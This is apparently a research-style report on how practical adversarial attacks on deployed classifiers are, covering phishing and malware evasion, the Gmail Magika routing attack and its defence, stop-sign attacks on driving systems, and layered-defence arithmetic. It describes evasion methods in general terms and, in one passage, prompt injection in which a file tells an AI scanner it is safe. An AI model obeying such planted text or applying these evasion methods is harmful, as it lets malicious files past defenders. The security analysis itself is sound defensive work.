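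A blocked spammer usually cannot tell which layer was responsible, so an algorithm has no clear signal to optimise against. The same post may also get different responses at different times. One author worked at Facebook's parent company, which gives the description some authority, but the paper does not report how many spammers get through all four layers.

Query-based attacks may also work less well against commercial services than laboratory results suggest. Published studies have claimed success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports lower effectiveness against image classifiers on cloud services, and attributes the difference to common mistakes in how researchers measure these attacks.

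#### What phishers do

Apruzzese and colleagues also examined phishing pages that a commercial detector could not classify confidently. The detector compares a page's logos, login forms and general look with those of well-known companies. In July 2022 it analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain, all of them imitating frequently targeted websites. The researchers reviewed about 4,600 of these until they found 100 that looked like possible adversarial examples.

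The phishers used simple methods. They changed the style of the company's name in 25 pages, blurred the logo in 23, and cropped the logo or other parts of the page in 20. In other pages they left out the name or the logo. Some pages combined several of these methods. Phishers have used similar tricks against text recognition for decades, and the researchers concluded that these phishers were unlikely to have used gradients.

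However, this sample could have missed the most successful optimised attacks. The detector sent analysts only the pages it was uncertain about, so they would not have seen a page it confidently classed as harmless. In their talk, Apruzzese and colleagues answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)." They also acknowledge that nobody can reliably tell from a finished page whether its maker used an algorithm or guessed.

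The 100 pages are still evidence that criminals attack models, because blurring a logo so that a detector misses it is evasion. The argument concerns how attackers find their alterations, so it gives a company no reason to think that criminals leave its classifiers alone.

#### The cost of human effort

Researchers usually measure the effort a black-box attack takes by the number of queries, which can be misleading. In a 2021 competition, four teams got all ten of the phishing pages they were given past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked.

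| Place | Queries | Last submission | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (two people) | 320 | Day 42 | Expert changes to the pages' code |
| Second | 343 | Not given here | Not published |
| Third (one person) | 608 | Day 12 | Expert changes to the pages' code |
| Fourth | 9,982 | Not given here | Probably automated |

The winners' attack used the fewest queries. The third-placed contestant took much less time than the winners, although the winners had deliberately waited to see how others were doing. The fourth team may have spent the least human effort. A phisher who pays for labour but can query freely might prefer the fourth team's method, while one who has to avoid notice would prefer the winners'.

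The competition was also easier than a real attack in that contestants received a probability for every page they submitted. To see any output from the commercial detector described above, a phisher would have to subscribe to the product, visit the page and wait for it to appear on a blocklist.

Few studies contain the figures needed to apply the choice rule. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none measured human effort. Most (63%) used image data, and only 5% considered malware, phishing or intrusion detection. The claim that optimised attacks cost too much therefore rests on examples and practitioners' experience more than on measured costs.

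### Four comparisons

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) apply similar reasoning to published attacks. For each one, they ask who would want to carry it out and whether that person has an easier option.

**Altering a medical scan.** Researchers have shown that small changes to a scan can make a diagnostic model report cancer in a healthy patient or miss it in a sick one. Raff and colleagues object that someone who can secretly alter a scan inside a hospital could more easily alter the patient's record. This is convincing for an intruder who can reach both, but less so for someone who supplies the scan without access to the record, such as a dishonest clinic that sends images to an insurer.

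**Optimising malware.** A malware author can use a packer, a widely available tool that compresses or encrypts a program and restores it when it runs. Raff and colleagues consider packing an easier way to get past antivirus software than an optimised attack. But a detector may treat packing itself as suspicious, and optimised attacks have become easier to use.

*Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (Demetrio, Biggio and Roli, 2022) describes a software library that automates such attacks. The library adds content to parts of a Windows program that do not affect how it runs, such as the end of the file or unused space between sections. If the attacker has full access to a suitable detector, the library uses gradients to choose the bytes. If the attacker can only query the detector, it inserts material from harmless programs and keeps the combinations that lower the detector's score. Some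 of the resulting files also got past well-known commercial products that the researchers had not optimised against. The library has a command-line tool, so users do not have to write the algorithm themselves.

This weakens the premise that optimisation takes a lot of skill. It does not show that optimising is easier than packing, since Demetrio and colleagues did not compare the effort. Another method they describe needs thousands of queries and sometimes breaks the program, so the attacker has to test each version in an isolated environment.

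**Copying a translation service.** Researchers copied a commercial translation model for one pair of languages by submitting sentences and training their own model on the translations it returned. Raff and colleagues note that the service supported more than 100 languages, so copying every pair would take over 5,000 such attacks, each with its own collection of real sentences. A competitor who wanted every pair might as well build a translation service. But copying could be the better choice for someone who only wants to sell translations between English and German, because they need just one pair.

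**Wearing a patch on a hat.** Another group designed a printed patch that stops a face-recognition model from identifying the person wearing it. It worked much less well against other models. Raff and colleagues add that anyone who sees a strange sticker on someone's forehead will know the wearer is hiding something. That objection applies only if somebody is watching, and Gilmer and colleagues make the same distinction for cameras at an entrance, where a disguise must look natural if guards are present but otherwise only has to fool the camera.

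In all four cases, attacking the model becomes more attractive when the attacker's position or needs are narrower than Raff and colleagues assume. Their comparisons work well for a typical attacker with several options, but a company should check which options its own attackers have.

### Attack types by level of knowledge

Raff and colleagues also rate nine combinations of attack type and attacker knowledge. They call attacks that reveal training data "inversion" and put them in the same row as extraction.

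| | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Unrealistic | Unrealistic | Impractical |
| Inversion and extraction | Solvable | Solvable | Impractical |
| Evasion | Realistic | Realistic | Impractical |

"Realistic" means that an attacker could expect a reasonable chance of success. "Solvable" means that the attack could work, but defenders can counter it effectively without a more robust model, for example with differential privacy. "Unrealistic" attacks are unlikely unless the defender is negligent, and "impractical" ones require so much information that they take the attacker too much effort.

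Raff and colleagues say they inferred the values behind the grid's entries, including the probability of each attack, from the scenario and their own judgement. They did not count attacks, but some of their reasons come from experiments. In one study, grey-box attacks under realistic conditions succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for white-box attacks.

Raff and colleagues put the probability of poisoning at about zero. This is the hardest of their ratings to accept, because attackers have sent millions of e-mails to shift Gmail's spam filter. Their introduction also mentions that Twitter users taught Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversations, to produce racist messages. They leave Tay out of their case studies because the users did everything by hand. The rating may therefore be fair for algorithmic poisoning of a typical company's private data, but it is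 too low for any model that learns from the public.

The white-box column also has exceptions. An attacker can gain full knowledge of a model by breaking into a company, and Raff and colleagues treat a robust model as a second line of defence in that case. They also accept that customers can take apart a product installed on their own computers. Publicly available models are another exception.

### Evading network intrusion detectors

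Network intrusion detectors are hard to attack because outsiders have little access to them. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2023) points out that such a detector sends its alerts to the organisation's own staff. Outsiders see neither its scores nor its decisions, so they cannot refine an attack by querying it.

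The attacker also has to change real traffic. A detector usually works on features, which are numbers that describe a connection, such as the length of its largest packet. Researchers can change these numbers directly in an experiment, but a real attacker has to enlarge a packet and ensure that the change still has the intended effect after the detector processes the traffic. Many features depend on one another, so changing one often changes others.

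That leaves an outsider with two main options. The attacker can make random changes, which gives inconsistent results, or practise on a substitute model trained on similar traffic. An attacker following the choice rule would often pick a route that avoids triggering the detector at all, such as logging in with a stolen password and behaving like an employee.

#### The effect of retraining

Organisations often retrain detectors because normal traffic changes over time. elShehaby and Matrawy found that periodic retraining on recent data can make gradient-based attacks less effective, even if the new data contains no adversarial examples. Each update moves the boundary between normal and malicious traffic, so an alteration that worked against the previous model may fail against the updated one.

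Retraining limits how long an optimised alteration stays useful, so the attacker may have to prepare it again. It matters less to an attacker who makes random changes that take little effort. Retraining also gives attackers a chance to poison the detector if it learns from traffic they can influence, so the benefit depends partly on how carefully the organisation checks its new training data.

#### A small model without a special defence

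In May 2026, the same two researchers studied whether a detector's design alone could protect it. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026), they tested about 2,200 neural network configurations on one public dataset of network traffic. The networks had one to five hidden layers and used 12 to 123 features. They also varied the activation function, which determines how each unit responds to its inputs.

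The attacks succeeded more often against deeper networks. Their success rate also rose as the number of features grew beyond about 30, since more features give an attacker more places to make small changes. Some models were easier to fool with only 12 features than with 30, because almost any change affected an important feature.

The best design had one hidden layer, 30 features and the ReLU activation function, which outputs zero for every negative input. It labelled 99.94% of unaltered traffic correctly and took about 8 seconds to train. The networks it was compared with had four and five layers, used all the features and had been trained on adversarial examples. With a perturbation budget of 0.5, or half a standard deviation for each numerical feature, fewer than 30% of attacks succeeded against the small model, while success rates against the deep ReLU networks exceeded 50% and 60%.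 Attacks on deep networks with other activation functions almost always succeeded.

Part of this advantage may come from the attacks rather than the model. elShehaby and Matrawy attribute ReLU's benefit to gradient masking. Where a unit outputs zero, its gradient is also zero, so the attack has less information about how to change the input. Adversarial examples may still exist, and the experiment did not test attacks that make random changes instead of using the gradient. The comparison also left out a small model trained on adversarial examples, so it cannot show whether combining the two would be better.

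The paper acknowledges that gradient-based attacks are not very practical against intrusion detectors, and that simple blind changes are the most practical attacks. It reasonably argues that this makes a defence that needs no extra resources more attractive than one that needs many. But its results show how well the small model resists an attack that few outsiders could carry out, and provide little evidence about the attacks that outsiders are more likely to try.

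The experiment adds to the doubts about the phishing sample. When an attack fooled a deep network, the network usually stayed confident in its wrong answer, whereas the shallow network became much less certain even when its answer was still right. If phishing detectors behave the same way, most of the uncertain pages that analysts see would come from attacks that nearly worked.

### The record of real incidents

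In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. Among more than 1,600 reports, they found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". The consulting firm Gartner had predicted in 2020 that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples. The search results don't support that prediction, but they can't test it properly because the database covers AI failures rather than cyberattacks in general.

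In one of the better-documented cases, researchers in 2019 found a way past Cylance, an antivirus product with a machine-learning detector. To prevent false alarms, the product also had a list of features that marked trusted programs. The researchers worked out this list from a copy of the product and added text from trusted programs to malicious files, which the detector then passed. They reported the flaw publicly, and Raff and colleagues do not record any criminal use of it.

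The Cylance bypass would have been attractive under the choice rule. Working out the list of text to add took expertise, but anyone could then add it to many malicious files, so the effort per attack would have been small. The researchers could develop the bypass because Cylance sold its product to home users, who had it on their own computers. Raff and colleagues consider this one of the few cases in which a more robust model was among the only workable remedies.

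The other case was a crime against a government tax system in China that used face recognition to confirm the identity of people submitting invoices. Fraudsters obtained photographs of other people and turned them into deepfakes, synthetic videos in which the faces responded as a live person would. They submitted invoices under these identities and took $77 million.

The fraudsters evaded the model by giving it a convincing face, and nothing in Raff and colleagues' account suggests that they needed to search for a weakness in its mathematics. Attacking the model was worth the effort because little else prevented someone with a false identity from getting the money. Raff and colleagues suggest that registering users in person and giving each of them a cryptographic key would have prevented much of the fraud.

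An optimised attack has also worked against a production component that Gmail uses. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes the attack and notes that a real attacker might try random changes and keep the best ones instead of computing gradients.

#### What practitioners report

Surveys of practitioners are broadly consistent with the incident record. In a 2022 study summarised by Apruzzese and colleagues, Grosse and colleagues asked hundreds of practitioners about defending models against attacks, and the general response was "Why do so?" In an earlier survey of 28 companies, most participants did not know how to respond to questions about such attacks, and those who had concerns worried mainly about poisoning.

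These answers show that practitioners gave the problem a low priority, perhaps because they had seen few attacks or because they had never looked for them. Another study from 2021 quotes a developer who had never thought about securing machine-learning models. A team that does not check for attacks on its models will not report many, so the surveys and the incident database may both miss attacks for this reason.

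### Attacks that nobody reports

Successful evasions are hard to count because the model treats the malicious input as harmless. If a company finds malware, investigators may establish that it arrived by e-mail without asking why the classifier let it through. Even if they ask, they may not be able to tell a file optimised to evade the classifier from one it would have missed anyway. Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about failures, as do criminals about methods that work.

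Some attacks should leave clearer traces than quiet evasion does. Poisoning that ruins a spam filter causes complaints from users, and a large fraud leaves a gap in the accounts. So the low number of reports is better evidence that these visible attacks are rare than that quiet evasion is. Published cases also overrepresent attacks by researchers, who gain from disclosing what they find.

A company could learn more from its own data than from public reports. Raff and colleagues recommend that organisations check a random sample of a model's predictions by hand. Such a sample would include confident predictions, which the phishing study left out. For example, if analysts examine 1,000 randomly chosen messages that a filter passed and find no evasion, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of passed messages involve evasion, assuming they would recognise it. A service that passes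 a million messages a day could still be letting through nearly 3,000 attacks daily.

### Whether attacks on models are becoming cheaper

The studies behind the argument against optimised attacks mostly date from 2018 to 2023. AI models have since become much better at writing software, and an attacker could use them to build the kind of tool that Berlin described as the expensive part. Separately, Raff and colleagues predicted that attacks on models will eventually become the easiest route as companies improve their ordinary security.

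Cheaper AI assistance would also help with the rival routes, since a model that can write attack software can also write a fake login page. The same percentage saving is worth more on the more expensive route, however. Suppose AI assistance cuts the effort on both routes by 90% in the invented example at the start of this section. Preparing the altered PDF for a single company costs $1,000 instead of $10,000, and its value rises from −$7,500 to $1,500. The fake login page saves $180, which raises its value from $1,300 to $1,480, so the altered PDF becomes slightly better even against one company.

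Whether this has happened depends on how much time and money attackers save on each route, and on how much defenders gain from the same models. A study could measure the attackers' side by giving people of similar skill the same objective, with and without AI assistance, and recording which route they choose and how long it takes. Counting queries would not be enough, because most of the savings would be in human effort.

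Language models have already made one kind of evasion easy. If a company uses a language model to examine suspicious files or e-mails, an attacker can include a sentence saying that the material is safe. Writing such a prompt injection takes minutes and requires no gradient, substitute model or programming, so the premise that attacks on models take a lot of skill and time does not hold here.

The sentence may well fail, since only about 2% of the distinct submissions to the competitions described in the previous section achieved their aim. However, an attacker who was going to send the file anyway loses almost nothing by adding it. The main risk is exposure. Ordinary programs and invoices would not normally contain text addressed to an AI scanner, so a defender can search for such text and may catch a file that would otherwise have got through.

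## When a model's error becomes a system's failure

A model's wrong output causes harm only when something acts on it. In Gmail's malware filter, researchers found a model whose errors could let a malicious file bypass the scanner best equipped to catch it. In a driving simulator, attacks that fooled a stop-sign detector up to 71% of the time never made the car run a stop sign. Both models were easy to fool, so robust accuracy does not explain the difference.

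### Gmail's file-type router

The Gmail case comes from *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, a 2025 study by Milad Nasr and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind. Running the most advanced malware detectors on every attachment would be too slow and expensive, so Gmail divides the work into three steps:

1. Signature check. A fast scanner looks for obvious features of malware.
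2. Routing. If the scanner finds nothing, one or more classifiers work out what type of file it is. One of them is Magika, a neural network that Google has published as open-source software.
3. Specialised scan. The file goes to a scanner for its type, such as one for PDFs or one for Windows programs, which looks for subtler signs of malware.

Magika identifies a file's type but does not judge whether the file is malicious. Google added it because it identified files better than the older rules did, and reported that 11% more files reached specialised scanners as a result. The model therefore improved the filter's handling of ordinary mail, but it also gave attackers a new target.

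An attacker with a malicious PDF would normally have to disguise it from a scanner designed to find malicious PDFs. If Magika mistakes the file for a Windows program, the file goes to a scanner that isn't designed for PDFs. The attacker only has to change what type of file it seems to be, which is much easier than hiding what it does. Improving the PDF scanner would not help, because it never receives the file.

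Magika's developers had not designed it to resist such attacks. They said so when they published it, and invited other researchers to send them adversarial examples.

### How the search works

When the study began, the published version of Magika had the same parameters as the one in Gmail. The researchers suspected this and confirmed it by sending several samples through Gmail, which handled them as the public version did. Anyone could therefore carry out a white-box attack by downloading the model and searching for its errors, without querying Gmail.

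Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file: 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. Nasr and colleagues adapted a search method that two of them had helped to develop for finding text that makes language models misbehave. It works roughly as follows:

1. Find bytes that can change without damaging the file, such as the text of a comment.
2. Use the gradient to work out which of these bytes have the most influence on Magika's answer.
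3. Try many replacement values for those bytes, and keep the one change that brings the model closest to a wrong answer.
4. Repeat until the model gives the wrong file type.

The researchers first tested 1,130 files, ten of each type that Magika recognised, without requiring the altered files to still work. Changing five bytes was enough to fool Magika in 90% of cases. They then tested seven common formats, including PDFs, Word documents and ZIP archives, and allowed only changes that kept the file valid. With 13 changed bytes, the attack succeeded in at least 90% of cases for every format. With no limit on the number of bytes, it always succeeded.

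Thirteen bytes is 0.8% of what Magika reads, even in a file of several megabytes. Nasr and colleagues point out that this proportion is similar to that in other attacks on models. The number of bytes is small partly because Magika reads so little of each file.

### The test on Gmail itself

Getting a file through Gmail took more than fooling Magika, because Gmail also applies rules based on file extensions. It refuses attachments ending in ".exe", and it appeared to send files ending in ".pdf" to the PDF scanner regardless of Magika's classification. The researchers therefore removed the extension from a malicious PDF. They had chosen a PDF that popular antivirus products did not detect, so that the signature check would not stop it, and they also altered it to mislead older file-identification tools. Gmail delivered the message to a second account they controlled.

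The PDF opened normally on Ubuntu 22, a Linux operating system. On some other systems, the file might not open without its extension, and the attacker would have to persuade the recipient to add it back. The extension rule did not stop the message, but it could still make the attack less likely to succeed.

This proof of concept shows that the route existed, but not how often it would work. The 90% figure is the share of files that Magika mislabelled, and the researchers did not send all those files through Gmail. They also assumed that an attacker could get past the signature check by using new malware. They confirmed that the altered files in the proof of concept could still do harm, but did not confirm this for the other files.

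The study does not report what happened when the researchers sent the same PDF without its extension but with its bytes unchanged. Popular antivirus products had already missed this file, so it is hard to tell how much of the success came from fooling Magika.

As with other malicious files, the number of bytes changed is a weak measure of the attacker's effort. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge this and use it mainly to compare defences. The attacker's effort goes mostly into finding bytes that are safe to change and obtaining a model to search with. In this case, Google had published the model.

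Optimised attacks are rarely the easiest way to reach a goal, but this one could be worthwhile for an attacker who already has malware that the PDF scanner would catch. The attacker does not have to change the malicious part of the file and can reuse the method on other files.

### Defending the router

The researchers looked for a way to keep Magika public while making attacks developed on it fail against Gmail's private version. They assumed the attacker had the public code, similar training data and enough computing power to train substitute models, but not the private model's parameters.

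Retraining the model from a different random starting point helped at first. With ten changed bytes, adversarial examples made with one such model fooled another only 35% of the time, compared with about 90% when the attacker had the target's own parameters. However, an attacker who trained several substitute models and searched for changes that fooled all of them could nearly match the original success rate. Changing which parts of a file the model read made the attack harder, but attackers with enough substitutes still succeeded more than 90% of the time.

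Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, made the model less accurate on ordinary files. Training it to withstand ten changed bytes lowered its accuracy from 99% to 97%, and training it to withstand 15 lowered it to below 90%. Even the drop to 97% triples the number of ordinary files that the model mislabels. A mislabelled file may go to the wrong scanner, so this defence would make misrouting more common even when nobody attacks the router. Attacks that changed more bytes than the model had seen in training still succeeded nearly every time.

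The defence Google deployed in Gmail scrambles the bytes before they reach the model. It borrows from AES, a standard encryption method that mixes blocks of 16 bytes in several rounds using a secret key. The private model trains on the scrambled bytes, so the patterns it learns depend on the key. An attacker without the key can train substitute models with other keys, but changes that fool those models seldom fool the private one.

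Full encryption would also hide the patterns that the model needs to identify a file. Accuracy fell significantly as the researchers added rounds, so they used only one. They say that a single round does not greatly reduce accuracy, and it adds less than a microsecond per file.

| Version of Magika | What the attacker has | Bytes changed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, altered files may be broken | The model's parameters | 5 | 90% |
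| Original, altered files stay valid | The model's parameters | 13 | 90% |
| Retrained from a new starting point | One substitute | 10 | 35% |
| Scrambled input | 512 substitutes with other keys | 50 | 20% |

The difference between the second and last rows overstates the effect of scrambling alone, because the attacker in the last row also lacks access to the parameters. The second row also covers only seven formats, while the defence tests used files of all types. But without scrambling, an attacker with many substitutes could largely make up for the missing parameters, so scrambling probably accounts for much of the improvement.

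The defence does not protect against someone who steals the key and the parameters, and an attacker who can query the private model many times may also get past it. Nasr and colleagues wanted only to stop the router being the weakest part of the filter. They did not measure how easily attackers could get past the specialised scanners, so the study cannot show whether they succeeded.

### Stop signs that the car has already seen

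Magika gives one answer per file, and Gmail acts on it immediately. A car's sign detector examines many images of the same sign as the car approaches, which gives the rest of the system a chance to recover from errors.

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether published attacks on stop-sign detectors would make a car run the sign. They printed full-size stop signs with patterns from three attacks and filmed them from the road at distances of 4 to 45 metres. They ran the videos through four object detectors to measure how often each recognised the sign at each distance. They then used these detection rates in a simulator that included the rest of a self-driving system, with ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

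The attacks' average success rates against the detectors ranged from 5% to 71%. No attack made the car cross the stop line at speeds where it handled unaltered signs properly.

The main reason was the tracker, which combines detections from separate images into a lasting record of an object. With the settings used in Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, a tracker creates this record after four detections in a row and deletes it only after six misses in a row. The planning software can therefore brake for a sign that the detector misses in the current image.

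To succeed, the attack has to keep the sign out of this record until the car is too close to stop. The distance a car needs to stop from speed *v* with deceleration *a* is

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

A car travelling at 30 mph (13.4 m/s) and braking hard at 6 m/s² needs 15 metres to stop. In one of the attacks, the detector still recognised the altered sign in 90% of images taken between 15 and 20 metres away. The tracker had therefore recorded the sign before the car reached the last point where it could stop in time.

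The 71% figure also overstates the attack's effect. It is an average over nine distance ranges, and much of the measured success came from the five farthest, where the detector did not recognise the unaltered sign either. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector recognised the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one.

#### An attack designed for the whole system

Wang, Luo and colleagues then improved the attacks with two changes to how an attacker prepares the pattern. One was to concentrate on the distances that matter, from where the detector can first recognise the sign to where the car must start braking.

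The other was to practise on signs in a realistic mix of sizes, whereas earlier attacks had treated all sizes as equally common. A sign of real size *L* at distance *D* has the size *s* = *Lf*/*D* in an image, where *f* is the camera's focal length. As the camera approaches at a constant speed, the sign grows slowly in the image at first and faster as it gets near, so the number of images at each size is proportional to 1/*s*². The camera therefore records about four times as many images with the sign near 40 pixels wide as with it near 80.

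The table compares the original and improved attacks. It leaves out speeds at which the car also failed to stop for unaltered signs.

| Attack and detector | Success at all distances | Success at the distances that matter | Runs in which the car crossed the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 against YOLO v2 | 71% → 88% | 33% → 85% | 0% → 100% |
| FTE against YOLO v3 | 53% → 70% | 34% → 66% | 0% → 70% |
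| FTE against YOLO v5 | 41% → 62% | 27% → 57% | 0% → 63% |

The overall success rates rose by only about 20 percentage points, but the share of runs in which the car crossed the line rose from zero to between 63% and 100%. A tester who looked only at the first column would miss most of this change. The change also shows that the tracker had protected the car only against attacks whose designers did not take it into account.

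Even the original attacks could cause failures when the car braked more gently. At a deceleration of 3.4 m/s², a car travelling at 35 mph needs 36 metres to stop instead of 20, so it must detect the sign from farther away, where attacks work better. The original attack on YOLO v5 never made the car cross the line under harder braking, but under gentler braking it did so in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with those of Autoware, another self-driving system.

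The researchers also tested a printed T-shirt that hides pedestrians from detectors. The original version led to collisions in 47% of simulated runs on average, and an improved version in 82%. They do not report how often the car hit a pedestrian in ordinary clothes, so it is unclear how many of these collisions the T-shirt caused. All these attacks assumed white-box access, and the results come from one simulated system.

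### Commercial cars that remember signs

Drivers of many commercial cars already rely on sign recognition. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four recent car models from popular brands in the United States by trying to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs from them with patterns from three published attacks. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the patterns on two publicly available detectors and hoped the patterns would also fool the cars.

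The researchers drove each car past the altered signs three times on the roof of a car park. An attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed to see it. Of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public detector, 28 failed every time and two succeeded every time. Both successes involved stop signs and the same car. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% for attacks on unfamiliar models in the original papers.

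*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, a 2019 study, reported that its altered signs consistently fooled a commercial car in real driving conditions. The later results are consistent with this, since one of the four cars was also easy to fool with the right pattern, but they show that success against one car is weak evidence of success against another.

The many failures may be partly because the cars keep signs in memory. The researchers showed each stationary car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present. An ordinary tracker would have deleted its record of the sign after about three seconds.

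This kind of memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. Suppose a car has *m* separate opportunities to detect a sign, and an attack succeeds with probability *x* at each. Hiding a real sign requires success every time, while a fake sign has to fool the car only once:

$$P(\text{hide}) = x^m, \qquad P(\text{fake}) = 1 - (1 - x)^m.$$

With five opportunities and a 50% success rate at each, an attacker hides the sign 3% of the time but gets the car to accept a fake one 97% of the time. Wang, Xie and colleagues reassessed published white-box attacks using a version of these formulas that lets the success rate vary with distance. The average success rates of three hiding attacks fell from 57% to 7%, from 87% to 45% and from 48% to 5%. A sign-faking attack from the same paper as the second hiding attack reached 88%.

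The formulas treat each opportunity as independent, which is doubtful. A pattern that fools a detector at 20 metres may well fool it at 18, so hiding a sign may be easier than the formulas suggest. Every combination in the tests either always failed or always succeeded, as one would expect if some patterns work on a car and others don't.

Memory also cannot explain the differences between the cars. Every attack failed on the one car without memory, and the car that two attacks fooled had it. Some attacks may have failed because patterns designed on public detectors did not fool the cars' own detectors at any distance.

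The low test speed may also have made the stop sign harder to hide. The cars travelled at 5 mph, so they took about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres before the sign. At 30 mph they would have taken less than four seconds, leaving fewer opportunities to detect the sign. The tests also measured only what the car displayed. A driver who sees the sign may brake even if the display does not show it.

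### Small errors that cause collisions

A later study found that errors that look small in a model can still make a real car crash. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, drove a full-size Volkswagen at 20 km/h along a street with parked cars while software altered its sensor data. They used 72 disturbances, such as artificial rain, blur and noise. The disturbances show how errors spread through a system, although they were not attacks, since nobody had chosen them to fool a particular model.

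The researchers tested two systems. One used a neural network to turn camera images directly into steering commands. The other used lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, to detect obstacles, and then planned a path around them. The researchers first measured each disturbance's effect on recorded data. If their software could apply the disturbance fast enough, they then tested it while driving the car.

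| Disturbance | Effect on recorded data | Effect on the car |
|---|---|---|
| Random thinning of lidar points | 26% of detections lost | Completed the route at every intensity |
| Impulse noise in lidar data | 4% of detections lost | Failed at every intensity |
| Raindrops in camera images | Average squared steering error of 0.80 | Completed the route at the highest intensity |
| High-pass filter on camera images | Average squared steering error of 0.10 | Collided after 96% of the route at the highest intensity |

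In the lidar tests, parked cars sometimes disappeared from the data for a few images and then reappeared. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that even a brief gap can lead to a collision, and that repeated gaps can stop the planning software from settling on a path. These gaps are not visible in an average detection rate, because a system can detect a car in more than 94% of images and still lose it at the moment it has to steer.

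In the camera system, by contrast, a small steering error moves the car slightly, which changes the next image and therefore the next steering command. If the errors are mostly in one direction, the car drifts. Tests on recorded data cannot reveal this drift, because the recording continues along the original path no matter what the model outputs.

The study lists one outcome for each disturbance and intensity, so chance may explain some of the mismatches. The study is still good evidence that a model's average error poorly predicts which disturbances are dangerous.

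### What decides whether an error spreads

The effect of a model's error depends heavily on where the model sits in the system. A router's error affects which checks a file goes through, while a sign detector passes its errors to software that combines them with earlier observations. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, a 2020 paper by Ivan Evtimov and colleagues, reports that an examination of deployed systems with millions of users often found vulnerabilities in the code that combined several models' outputs. If one model failed to stop an invalid input, the models after it received data their designers had not planned for, a kind of flaw that making each model more accurate does not fix.

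A later check can stop an error only if it does not depend on the output that was wrong. Gmail's extension rule met this condition because it sent files ending in ".pdf" to the PDF scanner however Magika classified them. The specialised scanners did not, because Magika helped to decide which of them received a file. In a car, lidar could detect a pedestrian that the camera misses. Wang, Luo and colleagues suggest this but did not test it, and they note that it would not be a complete defence.

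A check also has to work in time. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, from 2026, describes earlier work by Sato and colleagues in which patches on a road surface made an automated steering system leave its lane within a driver's reaction time, so even a driver who notices immediately may be too late to prevent it.

How long an error must last depends on the attacker's objective. Someone who wants a car to run a stop sign has to keep the sign undetected from the moment it becomes visible until the car can no longer stop in time. Someone who wants the car to brake suddenly may need the detector to accept a fake sign only once. An attacker who wants to steer a car to a particular place has to keep misleading it for much of the journey. *Beyond Crash* (2026) describes such an attack, in which a vehicle drives ahead of the victim and displays changing patterns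 on a screen at its rear. The attack succeeds if the victim's car reaches an area the attacker has chosen.

Defenders have more chances to notice an attack that must keep working over time. Evtimov and colleagues observed that physical adversarial examples often fooled a model in some video frames but not in others, and they recommend treating such inconsistency as a possible sign of attack. This works best for systems that can safely wait for more evidence. If a car ignored a stop sign because the detections were inconsistent, the attack would have succeeded.

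Attackers who can retry also have an advantage. Evtimov and colleagues seldom succeeded at the first attempt, even with full knowledge of the systems, so they recommend that a system stop responding after several suspicious inputs. This can slow down an attacker who has to test files on Gmail itself, but it did nothing against one with the original Magika, who could test files privately and send only the one that worked.

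An attacker who wants to harm a particular driver may get only one chance, when that driver passes the altered sign. An attacker who does not care which car runs the sign can leave it in place and wait. If the attack works on one car in a hundred, and 1,000 cars pass before anyone removes the sign, about ten will fail to detect it. The detector may be equally robust in both cases, but the second attacker is far more likely to succeed.

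## How stages change a robustness assessment

A company that hardens its mail filter wants to know how much this reduces the chance that its files will be stolen. The filter's robust accuracy is not enough to determine this, because a theft also depends on what happens after the filter, how often the attacker can try and what the attacker has learned beforehand. Accounting for these factors can make an improvement in the filter look much smaller, and can make an attack look more likely than it did from the filter's test alone.

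### The end-to-end success rate

The end-to-end success rate is the probability that an attacker reaches the objective through all the stages it requires. For an attack with three stages, *S*₁, *S*₂ and *S*₃,

$$P(\text{objective}) = P(S_1) \times P(S_2 \mid S_1) \times P(S_3 \mid S_1, S_2).$$

The vertical bar means "given", so the second factor is the chance that an attack that has passed the first stage also passes the second. The formula holds whether or not the stages depend on each other.

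In an invented example, an altered PDF gets past the mail filter with probability 0.9. If it does, the recipient opens it in an unpatched reader and the exploit runs with probability 0.3. If that happens, the attacker gets the company's files out through the firewall with probability 0.2. One message therefore leads to a theft with probability 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.054. If the company hardens the filter so that the PDF passes with probability 0.2, the probability of theft falls to 0.012.

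The filter's failure rate and the attacker's success rate both fall by 78%. Out of 100 such messages, the hardened filter stops 70 more than before but prevents only about four thefts, because most of those 70 would have failed later anyway. The 90% success rate against Gmail's file-type model would also be only one factor in a calculation like this.

### Why multiplying separate rates is wrong

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the usual calculation for layered defences, which multiplies the probabilities that each layer misses an attack, and notes that it requires the layers to fail independently. Rates from separate tests should therefore be used in the formula only if that condition holds.

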